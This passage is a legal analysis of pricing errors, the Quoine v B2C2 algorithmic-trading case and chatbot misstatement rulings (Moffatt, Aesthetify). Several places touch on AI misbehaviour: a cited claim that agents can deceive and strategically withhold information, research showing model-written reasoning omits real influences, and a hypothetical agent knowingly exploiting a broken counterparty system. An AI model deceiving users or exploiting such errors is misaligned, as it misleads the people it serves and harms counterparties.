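Thirteen days after the Singapore appeal, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a similar case (VIII ZR 79/04) without needing to consider what the buyer knew. Ackermann (2013), in a Bonn law journal, explains that an employee set a laptop's price at 2,650 euros and entered it correctly in the seller's inventory system, but a fault changed it to 245 euros when software transferred it to the website's database. A customer ordered the laptop and received it.

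The court let the seller rescind the contract, which means cancelling it and having each side return what it received. Section 119 of the German Civil Code allows this when a person's statement did not express what they meant, and the court treated the faulty transfer like a slip of the pen. Under German law, the seller can cancel whether or not the buyer knew of the mistake, but it must act without undue delay. As with a message garbled in transmission, it must also compensate a buyer who relied on the contract, unless the buyer knew or should have known of the mistake.

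Ackermann criticises the court for not addressing whose mistake it was. The employee who set the price had made no mistake. The court in effect treated an error elsewhere in the seller's operation as the seller's own, without explaining why. This allows any company whose prices pass through several programs to rely on a mistake that no employee made.

Reasoning reported in a later case before the OLG Düsseldorf, a regional appeal court, took the same approach to a glaringly low web price. It did not matter whether someone had mistyped the price or its transfer had failed. The seller's message that it was cancelling because of a "system error" was enough to give notice of rescission, because the customer could see that the price was the reason.

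An American seller also escaped a contract without showing that the buyer knew of the mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 2001, a newspaper's errors led a car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. Brian Donovan offered to pay the advertised price, and the dealer refused. The court found that a contract existed but allowed the dealer to rescind it, because the dealer had made an honest mistake and had not taken on the risk of it. Enforcing the contract would also have been unconscionable, since the dealer had paid about $35,000 for the car.

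In Singapore the dealer would probably have lost, because the advertised price was 32% below the intended one, and a buyer could easily believe that a used car was on sale at that price. A German court would probably have let the dealer cancel but made it pay Donovan's wasted expenses.

### When the company's own screen promises money

A gambling website can make a different kind of mistake by displaying a prize the company never meant to award. The law of unilateral mistake is of little use to the company here. The error appears after the player has paid the stake, so the player could not have noticed it when making the contract. The outcome depends instead on the contract's terms about errors.

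Three English cases show how much this can vary: *Green v Petfre* (2021), the Court of Appeal's *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024) and the High Court's *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (2025).

| Case | Player's claim | Win on the company's records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green* | About £1.7 million | About £1.7 million | Player won |
| *Parker-Grennan* | £1 million | £10 | Player lost |
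| *Durber* | £1,097,132.71 | £20,265.14 | Player won |

Andrew Green won money in an online blackjack game run by Petfre, which trades as Betfred. The company refused to pay, citing a software defect that had made winning too easy and terms that excluded liability for malfunctions. The court ordered it to pay in full, as DLA Piper reports. *The House Always Wins…or does it?*, a commentary by the law firm Poppleston Allen, says the court found the exclusion clauses neither transparent nor fair. Betfred's position was also weak because both the screen and its own records confirmed the win.

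Joan Parker-Grennan paid £5 to play an instant-win game from Camelot, which then ran the UK's National Lottery. Players won by matching numbers in two parts of the screen. Her two 15s flashed, and a message congratulated her on winning £10. The screen also showed two 1s, which carried a prize of £1 million but were not flashing. She noticed them, took a screenshot and rang Camelot. A coding error in the animations had produced the extra match. The error affected 0.24% of plays over the 36 hours before Camelot found it.

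The Court of Appeal held that the player had won £10. Under Camelot's game procedures, winning numbers would turn white and flash, a message would state the amount, and each play could win only one prize. She had accepted the terms by clicking a button, and the court considered this enough to bind her because the terms were easy to reach, in plain English and not unusual. The judges added that any reasonable player would have understood the result from the screen alone.

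Nothing on Corrine Durber's screen suggested a mistake. In October 2020 she was playing a game on Paddy Power's website that sent some players to a jackpot wheel. She clicked to spin the wheel, and it stopped at the "Monster Jackpot". The company paid her the much smaller "Daily Jackpot", because its random number generator had selected that prize before the wheel began to turn. Someone working for the supplier had swapped the labels of the two jackpots while updating the game. The error lasted 48 days and affected 14 plays.

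Paddy Power relied on two clauses. Under one, if the screen and the server disagreed, "our records shall be regarded as definitive". The other excluded liability for "systems or communications errors". The judge rejected the first defence because the rules of the game told players to "spin the jackpot wheel to determine" which jackpot they would win, and the company's own terms gave the game rules priority over the other conditions. He rejected the second because the systems had done exactly what a person had mistakenly programmed them to do. Paddy Power had mentioned "human errors" separately in other clauses but not in this one, and the judge resolved the ambiguity in the player's favour. According to the BBC's *Gardener wins case against Paddy Power over £1m prize*, the judge awarded Durber the entire sum by summary judgment, without a full trial.

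The judge would also have refused to apply the exclusion clause because it was onerous and Paddy Power had not drawn attention to it, the same reason the car park's small print failed in *Thornton*. Hill Dickinson's *Exclusion of liability* (2025), another law firm's commentary, notes that this part of the Paddy Power judgment was obiter, meaning the decision did not depend on it.

Parker-Grennan and Durber therefore had different results mainly because the games' screens and rules differed. Camelot's rules explained how to recognise a win, and the screen was consistent with them. Paddy Power's rules described a wheel that determined the prize, but the wheel actually had no effect on it. The company's compliance director had used the word "determine" in his first witness statement and later tried to change it to "show". The Court of Appeal had already said that a case in which the final screen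 clearly announced £1 million might raise different questions.

The game's rules in *Durber* also contained the words "Malfunction voids all play and plays", but Paddy Power raised them only after the hearing and the judge disregarded them. A company with the same faulty wheel might have won with a better-prepared defence, so the case does not establish a general rule that customers get whatever a screen shows.

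### What a selling system should do

The simplest precaution is to hold an implausible price until an employee approves it. The Singapore printer was 98% below its proper price, the German laptop 91% and the Californian Jaguar 32%. Holding every reduction of more than half would have caught the printer and the laptop but missed the car. A threshold of 25% would have caught all three but would also hold up many ordinary discounts. A second check that compared the price with what the seller paid would have flagged the Jaguar without blocking every discount.

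The check has to come after the last transfer of data. In the German case the employee had entered the right price, so a check at entry would have found nothing wrong. The system should also check order quantities. Eleven people ordered more than 50 printers each from Digilandmall, and a limit of five per customer would have held those orders until someone reviewed them.

Confirmations need similar care. Rajah wrote that online sellers must ensure that automated responses correctly reflect their intentions. "We have received your order and will accept it when we send the goods" leaves the seller time to find an error, while "Successful Purchase" does not. According to guidance from bevh, the German e-commerce association, a seller that has neither accepted the order nor dispatched the goods only needs to tell the customer that there is no contract. Once it has done either, it must rescind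 the contract. Careful wording would not have helped the German laptop seller, because it had already delivered.

A shop's chatbot could weaken the shop's case by confirming a mistaken price. Suppose a customer asks whether a printer really costs 66 dollars, and the chatbot looks up the price in the same faulty database and says yes. The customer now has a reason to believe the price, and the shop will find it harder to prove that the customer knew it was a mistake. A chatbot should pass such a question to an employee when the price looks implausible. Digilandmall discovered its error through this kind of question.

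In games and prize draws, software can check the prize it is about to display against the one in the records. Testing the jackpot wheel after the update would probably have exposed the swapped labels on the first day. The judge in *Durber* also suggested that the company could have stated in the game's rules that it would verify large wins before they became final. A player would then see "Possible jackpot, awaiting verification" instead of a promise of £1 million.

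### An agent that finds a 75-dollar laptop

Suppose someone asks an AI shopping agent to buy a particular laptop as cheaply as possible. The agent finds eleven shops selling it for between 1,400 and 1,600 dollars and one selling it for 75 dollars, 5% of the usual price.

The agent should first look for an innocent explanation for the low price. The listing might be for a broken laptop, a spare part or the first of several instalments, or the shop might be running a promotion. Rajah expected a reasonable buyer to make the same enquiries. If a promotion explains the price, the agent can order in good faith. What follows assumes that it finds no explanation.

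If the agent orders the laptop anyway and receives a confirmation, the user probably has a contract in form but little chance of enforcing it. The price is an important term, and the agent's log shows that it compared twelve prices, which would look much like the friends' searches in Singapore. A note in the log such as "probable pricing error" would be as damaging as Chwee's chat. The Singapore Court of Appeal regarded deliberate silence about a suspected mistake as a possible form of sharp practice, so ordering only one laptop would not necessarily save the sale. Ordering 20 for resale, at an expected profit of 28,500 dollars, would make the user's position much worse.

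A German seller could rescind even if neither the user nor the agent had suspected a mistake. A Californian court would ask whether a loss of about 1,400 dollars on one laptop was severe enough to make the sale unconscionable, and the answer is less certain than it was for the Jaguar.

Several arguments support letting the agent buy. It works for the user, not the shop, and the shop could have checked its own prices. Some shops honour mistaken prices to keep customers happy, and if this one cancels, the user just gets a refund. In *Riverlate Properties v Paul*, a 1975 English case that the Singapore judges quoted, the court refused to make people give up a lucky bargain when they had not known of the other side's mistake.

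But this agent has spotted the mistake, so that defence does not apply. Scale is another reason not to buy, because a single typing mistake could ruin a small shop if agents exploited pricing errors. It took 784 people almost five days to order 4,086 printers, and news of the price had to spread by chat and email. Shopping agents that search continuously could place as many orders within minutes, before any employee could react.

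The agent would do better to pause and tell the user that the price looks like a mistake and that the shop may cancel the order. It can then ask the shop, "Is 75 dollars the correct price for this laptop?" If an employee who understands the question says yes, the user can buy the laptop and has a strong claim to keep it. An instant automated reply is much weaker evidence, because it may come from the same faulty database. If the user doesn't want to wait, the agent can include the question in the order, so that nobody can accuse the user of hiding the suspicion.

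An agent that never compares prices would serve users badly, even though a buyer who suspects nothing has a better claim in Singapore. If it cannot recognise a suspicious price, it cannot warn users about fake shops, and a court might see the omission as wilful blindness. Users also cannot rely on their own ignorance. Yeow's brother left the whole purchase to him, and the court treated the brother as knowing whatever Yeow knew. A seller could make the same argument about a user and a shopping agent, although assessing knowledge is harder when no human saw the price.

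## Erroneous algorithmic trades and whose knowledge counts

The six friends in the printer case left chat logs and emails that showed what they were thinking as they ordered. On an automated exchange, one program can make an offer and another can accept it while their owners are asleep, so if the price is absurd, a court cannot ask what anyone noticed at the moment of sale.

*Quoine v B2C2* is the leading case on this problem. Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where users traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. B2C2, an English company, was a market maker there, meaning it constantly offered both to buy and to sell and earned the difference between its two prices. Quoine itself did about 98% of the market making on the exchange, by its own estimate.

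### From a password change to a price of 10 bitcoin

The trial judgment of the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) and the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) together give a detailed account of what went wrong:

1. *Lost prices.* On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make matching changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Staff received no alert, because someone had disabled the error message.
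2. *A thin order book.* Quoine's earlier orders stayed open, and traders gradually used them up. By the late evening of 19 April, few offers to sell ether remained.
3. *Forced purchases.* Two users, the trading firm Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually estimated what it would cost them to buy that ether back at the prices on offer. With so few offers left, the estimate rose until both users appeared unable to repay. The software then began buying ether for them at the best available price, starting with Pulsar at 11.31 p.m.
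4. *Rising prices.* The first purchases cost about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, which was the normal rate. After Quoine's last old offer, at 0.04233, the software paid other traders between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin.
5. *The fallback price.* At 11.52 p.m. B2C2's program offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. No cheaper offers remained, so the exchange's software accepted.

B2C2 sold 309.25 ether that night for 3,092.5 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. At the normal rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12.4 bitcoin. Pulsar had 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange took more than 3,000 from it because the software never checked the balance.

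Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who had written almost all of its trading software, set the price of 10 bitcoin. The program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange and would have stopped working if it found too few. Boonen wanted it to run without supervision, so he added artificial prices to its internal copy of the order book. He originally set the selling price close to infinity. A later setting, which applied to every currency pair, worked out at about 50 bitcoin per ether, and in June 2016 he lowered the price to 10.

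Boonen said he chose 10 partly because an exchange might reject a higher price, and partly because he wanted a price good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted. The program limited the size of its orders, but it measured size by valuing ether at an internal benchmark of about 50 US dollars. An order for a modest amount of ether therefore stayed within the limit no matter how much bitcoin the buyer would have to pay.

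At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

### Why the trades stood

Quoine's first difficulty was that its own terms described a filled order as "irreversible". In March 2017 the company had posted a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told users it was changing the terms. The company therefore had to argue that Pulsar and Tomita had traded by mistake, and that B2C2 could not hold them to the bargain.

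The Court of Appeal rejected that argument by four judges to one. In the majority's view, Pulsar had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The printer seller had meant to charge one price but published another. Here, B2C2's program quoted the price that Boonen had designed it to quote, and the exchange's software bought at the best available price, as Quoine had designed it to do.

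The judges compared this with *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*, a 2008 English case about a payment for delays in unloading a ship. Statoil's employee agreed to a settlement after using the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement was binding because the date was only a reason for agreeing to it, not a term of the settlement. If courts apply this reasoning generally, they will seldom use the law of mistake to undo a trade between two programs that both ran as designed, even at a very unusual price.

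The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had treated the belief about the price as a mistake about a term. The majority rejected this but still examined what B2C2 had known, because they had left open whether equity can undo a contract over a mistake that is not about a term. They applied the rules on actual and constructive knowledge from the printer case.

B2C2's program was deterministic, so it could do only what it was written to do. The majority concluded that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted" by someone who was mistaken, and whether he set out to exploit that.

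The programmer's knowledge counts from the writing of the program until the contract forms. If Boonen had learned on 15 April that Quoine's price feed was down, and had left his software running in the hope of selling ether at 10 bitcoin, the court would have counted that knowledge against B2C2, even though his motives in June 2016 were innocent.

Boonen learned of the breakdown only after the trades. He had known that the order book might empty and that his program would then offer ether at 10 bitcoin, but he thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered forced purchases. The trial judge called the programming "opportunistic" but "in no respect sinister", and the majority saw no reason to disagree. They added that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

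The words "only ever" make the test hard to meet, because the seller is protected if the programmer had even one honest scenario in mind, such as a violent swing in the value of a new currency. The result also depends heavily on whether the judge believes the programmer. Quoine's expert argued that Boonen had lowered the price from 50 to 10 to make a sale more likely, and if Boonen had been a less convincing witness, the seller might have lost on the same code.

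### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, so he relied on the more flexible rules of equity. In his view, a court should ask whether every reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a fundamental error.

His main objection was that the majority left out the evidence that usually decides such cases. In the hare-skin case, for example, the court relied on how the trade normally priced skins. In B2C2's case, the majority looked mainly at what Boonen had thought ten months earlier, when nobody could know what the market would be like on the night of the trades. Quoine could win only by proving either that Boonen had foreseen this particular breakdown, which was impossible, or that he had believed every sale at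 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. An innocent explanation that Boonen had once imagined was enough to defeat the claim, although everyone could see that it was not what had happened.

B2C2's reaction supported this criticism. Boonen testified that when he saw the trades, he thought something incredible must have happened in the market. Lord Mance doubted that the thought lasted more than a second, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that prices elsewhere were normal. He also noted that the trial judge never mentioned the email about a database breakdown in the judgment.

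Thorley and the majority had both dismissed as "wholly artificial" a similar test that imagined the traders meeting on the exchange floor. Lord Mance replied that courts constantly judge people by what a reasonable person would have understood, such as when interpreting a contract or deciding whether someone was dishonest. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords". In his view, a company that uses one accepts some risk, but not the risk of being held to a contract that anyone could see came from a breakdown.

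Lord Mance also did not think that Quoine's carelessness should decide the case. The same trades would have followed, without anyone being at fault, if a mouse had eaten through the cable that carried the outside prices. Equity could also protect anyone who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. B2C2 would lose only a windfall, and he considered it unconscionable for the company to keep money that it had immediately recognised as the result of an error.

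### Objections to both approaches

Commentators were criticising the focus on the programmer before the Singapore Court of Appeal gave its judgment. In a blog post that the court quoted, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik argued that if only knowledge at the moment of the trade counts, anyone who trades by algorithm escapes the law of mistake, because no human knows about the trade at that moment. They also thought it unrealistic to treat a past programmer as knowing about a future mistake. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer likewise described the gap in time between the programming and the trade, and suggested that the programmer's original state of mind could be treated as continuing until someone changes the code.

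The majority answered that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not the exact one, but must have set out to exploit it. This test covers deliberate traps but doesn't help someone who loses a fortune because of a setting an honest programmer forgot, the kind of case Lord Mance had in mind.

His own approach is weak when automated systems resell goods before anyone finds the error. When Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin it had received. Nobody argued that those sales should prevent a reversal, but in another case such sales might prevent one, and the remedy would depend on how fast the software of the party that gained from the error traded.

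The other weakness of Lord Mance's rule is the difficulty of deciding how abnormal a price must be to undo a trade. A price 250 times the usual rate is obviously abnormal, but Pulsar also bought ether that night at prices from 0.05 bitcoin, 25% above the usual rate, to 1 bitcoin, 25 times that rate. A reasonable trader might attribute the highest of these prices to a breakdown and the lowest to a nervous market. The majority's rule would leave all of these trades in place, so traders could at least predict the outcome. Lord Mance's rule gives the fairer result in an extreme case but would produce more litigation about moderate ones.

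### What the error cost Quoine

The courts decided liability before they considered the amount of damages. Thorley refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because bitcoin's price had risen so much since 2017 that returning it would have caused the company substantial hardship. B2C2 had to claim money instead.

In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Thorley ordered Quoine to pay a provisional sum of 4 million US dollars into court. He based this on interest plus the bitcoin's value on the day after the trades, which even Quoine put at about 3.7 million dollars. He also awarded B2C2 about 640,000 Singapore dollars for legal costs and expenses, and 53,000 pounds for its expert.

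The final amount depended on whether B2C2 was entitled to more for the profit it could have made by trading with the bitcoin, and on whether a clause in Quoine's terms applied. That clause limited Quoine's liability to what the user had paid for the service, so the damages would be small if it applied. Thorley suspended the assessment until the end of the appeal, which Quoine lost except on a separate claim about trusts. No court appears to have published a final figure since, and the parties may have settled, so another exchange cannot use the case to estimate what a similar error would cost.

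### When nobody programmed the price

Suppose a developer trains a trading program in a simulated market and rewards it for making a profit. A market maker rents the program and trades with it. When an exchange loses its price feed, the program offers ether at 10 bitcoin. It learned to ask for more in thin markets because doing so had sometimes been profitable in training, and no programmer wrote the 10 bitcoin price.

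Neither Singapore court decided whose knowledge counts when a program sets prices that nobody chose. Thorley expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have "a mind of its own", and the majority limited their rule to deterministic programs. That limit is unclear for trained neural networks, which can also give the same output every time for the same input if the operator turns off the random element. Such a network would be deterministic in the usual sense, yet nobody would have chosen its prices. The majority's reasoning works only if someone chose the prices, and they noted that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses to new conditions.

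*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly criticizes attributing a programmer's intention to an algorithm, calling it a fiction that becomes more strained as the system's actions move further from what its developer or deployer contemplated. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that older comparisons between AI agents and programmed machines are no longer accurate, because agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information.

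The developer is the nearest equivalent to Boonen. It chose the reward and the training data, and it may have seen the program make extreme offers in tests. A court could ask whether the developer knew that the training would produce offers that only a mistaken buyer would accept. However, Boonen was a director of B2C2, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as the company's. An outside developer may never have heard of the exchange, and the market maker may have no access to the developer's test results. It would be odd for the validity of a sale to depend on what engineers knew at a company that was not a party to it.

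The case for looking at the deployer's knowledge is stronger, because the deployer makes the contract, takes the profit and can switch the program off. The majority's test already covers what "the person running the algorithm" learns before the contract forms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that under Indian law an agent's order binds the deployer if the agent is the deployer's instrument and acts within its scope. That rule determines who is bound by the sale, but not what that party knew about the other side's mistake.

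If courts examined only what the deployer actually knew, they would reward companies for not testing their programs. A market maker that never tested its program in an empty market could truthfully deny knowing about 10-bitcoin offers. The rule on wilful blindness would apply to a company that skipped the test because it suspected the result, but not to one that was merely careless.

The system's own records could also serve as evidence. An agent built on a language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts. Suppose it writes in its log, "Only a broken system would pay this. Place the order." The note was written at the time of the trade, so there is no gap in time of the kind that troubled the critics. A court could treat the note like Chwee's messages in the printer case and attribute it to the deployer. A more cautious court could use it as evidence of what the deployer would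 have learned by reading the log.

Such notes are not always reliable. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's written explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In one experiment, the correct answer to every example question was option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but gave other reasons for the choice. A log that didn't mention a mistake would therefore be weak evidence of innocence. Deployers might also stop keeping logs if courts used them only to prove guilt.

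A court could decide these cases without establishing anyone's actual state of mind. *Governing AI Agents* cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law can ascribe intentions to AI agents and hold them to objective standards. In trading cases, this would be close to Lord Mance's test, which works the same way whether a person wrote the price or a program learned it. This approach is probably more practical for a learning system, at least when the price is extreme.

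No court appears to have chosen between these answers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). But *Law at the Speed of AI* still lists open questions about liability for agents that carry out many steps on their own, and about how to divide responsibility when several AI systems in a supply chain contribute to a loss.

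### Cancelling trades by number

Stock exchanges have long cancelled "clearly erroneous" trades without investigating what anyone knew. Members agree in advance that the exchange may do this, and the rules define such a trade mainly by how far its price was from a reference price.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved common thresholds for American exchanges in October 2009. During normal trading hours, an exchange could cancel a trade if the price differed from the last reported sale by at least the following amount:

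| Share price | Minimum difference |
|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% |
| More than $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| More than $50 | 3% |

A trader generally had 30 minutes to ask for a review, and the exchange aimed to decide within another 30 minutes. The exchanges have since revised these rules, and in 2013 they began introducing price bands that block many extreme trades before they happen.

Under any such threshold, B2C2's sales at 250 times the market price would clearly have qualified for cancellation. The litigation took almost three years from the trades to the appeal judgment. A quick decision also limits harm to third parties, because buyers have less time to resell what they bought.

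Fixed numbers also have drawbacks. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, the exchanges cancelled trades that were more than 60% away from earlier prices, so someone who had sold at a 59% discount got no relief. A short deadline can also defeat a good claim. B2C2's email came more than six hours after the trades, so a 30-minute limit would have expired overnight, while the people involved were asleep. A cryptocurrency exchange that trades all night would need either a longer limit or software that identifies suspicious trades.

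### What a trading system should do

The Singapore International Commercial Court listed seven errors or omissions by Quoine and found that without them the company would have avoided liability, or very likely would have. Six of the seven concern the exchange's systems.

| What Quoine failed to do | What it would have achieved |
|---|---|
| Update the pricing program's login | Kept normal offers on the order book |
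| Leave the error message on | Alerted staff six days before the trades |
| Halt trading when the order book was empty | Prevented sales at fallback prices |
| Reject orders at abnormal prices | Kept the 10-bitcoin offers off the exchange |
| Set a price range for forced purchases | Stopped buying for Pulsar outside that range |
| Check the customer's balance | Limited Pulsar's payment to the 13.5 bitcoin it held |
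| Include a contract term on abnormal trades | Let Quoine cancel the trades afterwards |

Quoine added the contract term in September 2017, five months after the trades and well before any judgment.

A price limit needs a reliable reference price. If Quoine had allowed purchases only within 10% of the normal rate of 0.04 bitcoin, its software would have accepted the last of the old offers, at 0.04233, and rejected the next ones, at 0.05 and above. But the normal rate came from other exchanges, and the incident happened because the connection to them failed. A limit based on the exchange's own recent trades would have risen along with the mistaken prices. The system should therefore stop trading when it has no independent price for comparison, and report the reason to an employee.

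The ruling puts less pressure on a market maker in B2C2's position, since B2C2 won despite its fallback price. Even so, a program would be safer withdrawing its offers when data is missing than trading at an invented price. Boonen decided against stopping the program completely because he wanted it to run unattended, but it could pause trading on one exchange and continue on others. It should also calculate what the other side will pay. B2C2's internal benchmark valued the ether it sold at about 15,000 dollars, so checking the value of the bitcoin it was about to receive would have revealed the problem.

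If a company keeps a fallback price, the programmer should record when and why they chose it. In 2018 Boonen had to explain a price he had set in 2016, and the case depended on whether the judge believed him. A dated note such as "10 bitcoin: protects us if the market jumps; exchanges may reject more" would have been stronger evidence. For a learning system, the equivalent is a record of the reward, the tests in thin markets and the reasons for accepting the results.

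Finally, the system should stop once anyone responsible for it knows of an error. Under the majority's test, a company that discovers a broken price feed and keeps trading to profit from it may lose the contracts it makes afterwards. Alerts should therefore reach someone, at any hour, who can halt the program. If an AI agent concludes that the other side's system has failed, it should cancel its open offers and report the fault without waiting for that person to respond.

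## False statements by a company's own customer chatbot

The trading dispute depended partly on what a programmer had known ten months earlier. A customer who gets false information from a company's chatbot has less to prove, because neither *Moffatt*, the Canadian small-claims decision, nor the Hamm judgment required proof that anyone at the company knew the answer was wrong. Both companies lost, but on different grounds, and the difference affects how much a deployer gains from testing its chatbot. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision when it compared the two rulings in June 2026.

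### A refund the airline did not offer

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the part of the chatbot's reply quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

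The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and paid full fare for flights both ways. An employee had estimated by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had discussed when to apply for it. Air Canada refused the refund. It later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the answer had included the link.

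Moffatt had no lawyer and never mentioned negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, identified it as the relevant claim and applied five elements from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision, *Queen v. Cognos*.

| Element | Why it was met |
|---|---|
| Duty of care | Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer |
| Untrue or misleading statement | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy |
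| Negligence | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another |
| Resulting loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

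The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what it calculated Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. Moffatt therefore received roughly what the chatbot had promised, and Air Canada paid about as much for the false statement as it would have for a binding promise. The damages should have been C$670.88, because the tribunal made two ten-dollar addition errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.

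### Gaps in the reasoning

Rivers decided the case from written submissions and had no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. An Air Canada employee could have written the misleading sentence years earlier. If so, *Moffatt* concerns outdated text and offers less guidance on systems that compose their own answers.

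The finding of negligence is the weakest part of the decision. Rivers reasoned that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. That supports calling Moffatt's reliance reasonable, but it does not show how carefully the airline had built or tested its chatbot. In effect, the tribunal inferred carelessness from the error. DLA Piper describes the Canadian and German decisions together as "effectively holding companies strictly liable". That fits the outcome in *Moffatt*, but the legal test was still reasonable care, and an airline with good test records might persuade another tribunal that it had taken such care.

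The contractual defence is just as unsettled. Air Canada did not file the text of its tariff, the published conditions under which it carries passengers, so the tribunal never decided whether a tariff term could override a chatbot's answer. An airline that did file its tariff would still have to address the reasoning in *Thornton*, where the car park had not drawn the customer's attention to an unusual condition in time.

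### Three wrong answers about two doctors

The German case has a fuller record. The company Aesthetify offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two managing directors, known in Germany as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", also work there as doctors. Neither is a *Facharzt*, a doctor who has completed recognised specialist training and passed an examination.

On 3 April 2025 the company's chatbot gave three false answers about the two men. When a user asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes. It then described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine, and later in aesthetic treatments. Neither man held the first title, and the other two do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

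The company said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and given it only the company's own web pages and lists of common questions. The consumer association that brought the case could not confirm this, but both sides agreed that those texts never described the directors as specialists. However, the company had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the company on its website. The chatbot may have attached those titles to the directors, whose names were the best known, although the court did not look for the cause. The source documents contained no error, so correcting them would not have prevented the mistake.

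A week after the chat, the association sent the company a warning letter asking for 260 euros in costs and an undertaking to stop, backed by a contractual penalty. The company immediately switched the chatbot off and had it changed. It admitted that the answers were false and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it did not sign the undertaking or pay the costs. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25) the court granted everything the association had asked for.

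### Liability without fault

The main dispute under unfair-competition law was whether the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct.

The Hamm judges relied on a 2021 Federal Court of Justice decision about software that generated contracts from a customer's answers. That court treated the contracts as the provider's own work, although no employee had helped produce them. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the contract software combined passages people had written, while Aesthetify's chatbot may have composed its own sentences. They did not think this difference mattered, because in both cases the company had chosen to run the system and no person had decided on the individual output. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's commentary, summarises the test as responsibility for the tool together with sufficient influence over it.

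A lawyer can read every passage in a contract generator before launch, but nobody can read every answer a chatbot might give. This difference deserved more attention, and it could support either side. The company had less control over the exact wording, but it had also chosen to offer patients a tool whose output it could not check in advance.

Aesthetify also argued that it had breached no duty to check the chatbot, because it could not have foreseen the answers. The court replied that such duties matter when a business enables someone else to break the law, as an online marketplace may do for its sellers. It held that Aesthetify had committed the infringement itself, because the chatbot was not a separate party. On this reasoning, even thorough testing would not have prevented an injunction. The court also distinguished a 2013 ruling on a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, which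 had made liability depend on a failure to check. Sixteen days after the Aesthetify ruling, a regional court in Munich held that AI summaries were a search operator's own content (LG München I, 2026).

Finally, the company argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges answered that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answers because they think machines make fewer errors than people. They cited no evidence for this, and that trust may be changing as the public gains experience with chatbots. The judges argued more convincingly that the company would hardly have put the chatbot on its website if it had expected patients to distrust the answers.

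Fault matters again if the company breaks the injunction, because a court can fine it only for a culpable breach. A company that had installed a suitable filter, tested it and kept the results would have a defence if the chatbot produced one more false title. But German courts generally extend an injunction to statements that are the same in substance, so blocking only the exact words in the order would not be enough.

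### Using the repair against the company

The contractor added a prompt instruction telling the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt", and a keyword filter that removed the word from its answers. The filter presumably covered other forms of the word too, since all three false answers used the plural "Fachärzte". After the changes, the chatbot could no longer make such statements, but it probably also couldn't tell patients about staff who really were specialists.

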